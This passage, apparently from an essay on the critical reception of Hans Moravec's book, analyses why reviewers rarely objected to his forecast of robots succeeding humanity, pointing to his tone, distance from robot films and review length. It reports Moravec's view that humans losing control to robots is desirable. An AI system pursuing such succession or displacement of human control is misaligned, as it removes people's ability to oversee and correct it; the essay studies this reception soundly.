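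Moravec's tone made some readers more wary. Penrose was alarmed by the "equanimity" with which Moravec expected people to lose control, and Killheffer wondered whether the book itself would "plant the seeds of mistrust". Moravec also worked at least as hard to make readers welcome succession, by calling the robots children, but reviewers objected most often to the claim that succession was desirable. If his tone made reviewers less likely to object, it did so much more for the danger of succession than for its desirability.

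Several reviewers also seem to have wanted to separate the subject from robot films. Perrin complained that people mentioned robots only as "something funny from a movie". Waldrop contrasted Moravec's robots with the automatons of bad science-fiction films, and Kirkus began its 1998 review with the "clanking metal menaces of B-movies". After setting the book apart from such films, a reviewer would have found it awkward to warn readers about robots running amok.

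The length of the reviews explains the most. The seven reviews with any objection are the seven longest, each with more than about 1,100 words. The other nine have fewer than 1,000, and those in *Publishers Weekly*, *Booklist* and *Wired* have fewer than 300. Two of the seven long reviews warn of danger, so the warning doesn't look especially rare among them. The reviewers in the trade magazines barely had room to describe the book. Length is not the whole explanation, though, because an editor may give more space to a reviewer with an argument to make, and Leithauser and Holt had plenty of room but used it for other things.

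A "no" doesn't mean that the reviewer had never considered the objection. Perrin, reviewing two books for a Sunday newspaper, wrote about plastering rather than what robots might do to people. He had presumably thought about the subject, because he had written the entry "Human Impacts" for an encyclopedia of robotics, according to the note under his review.
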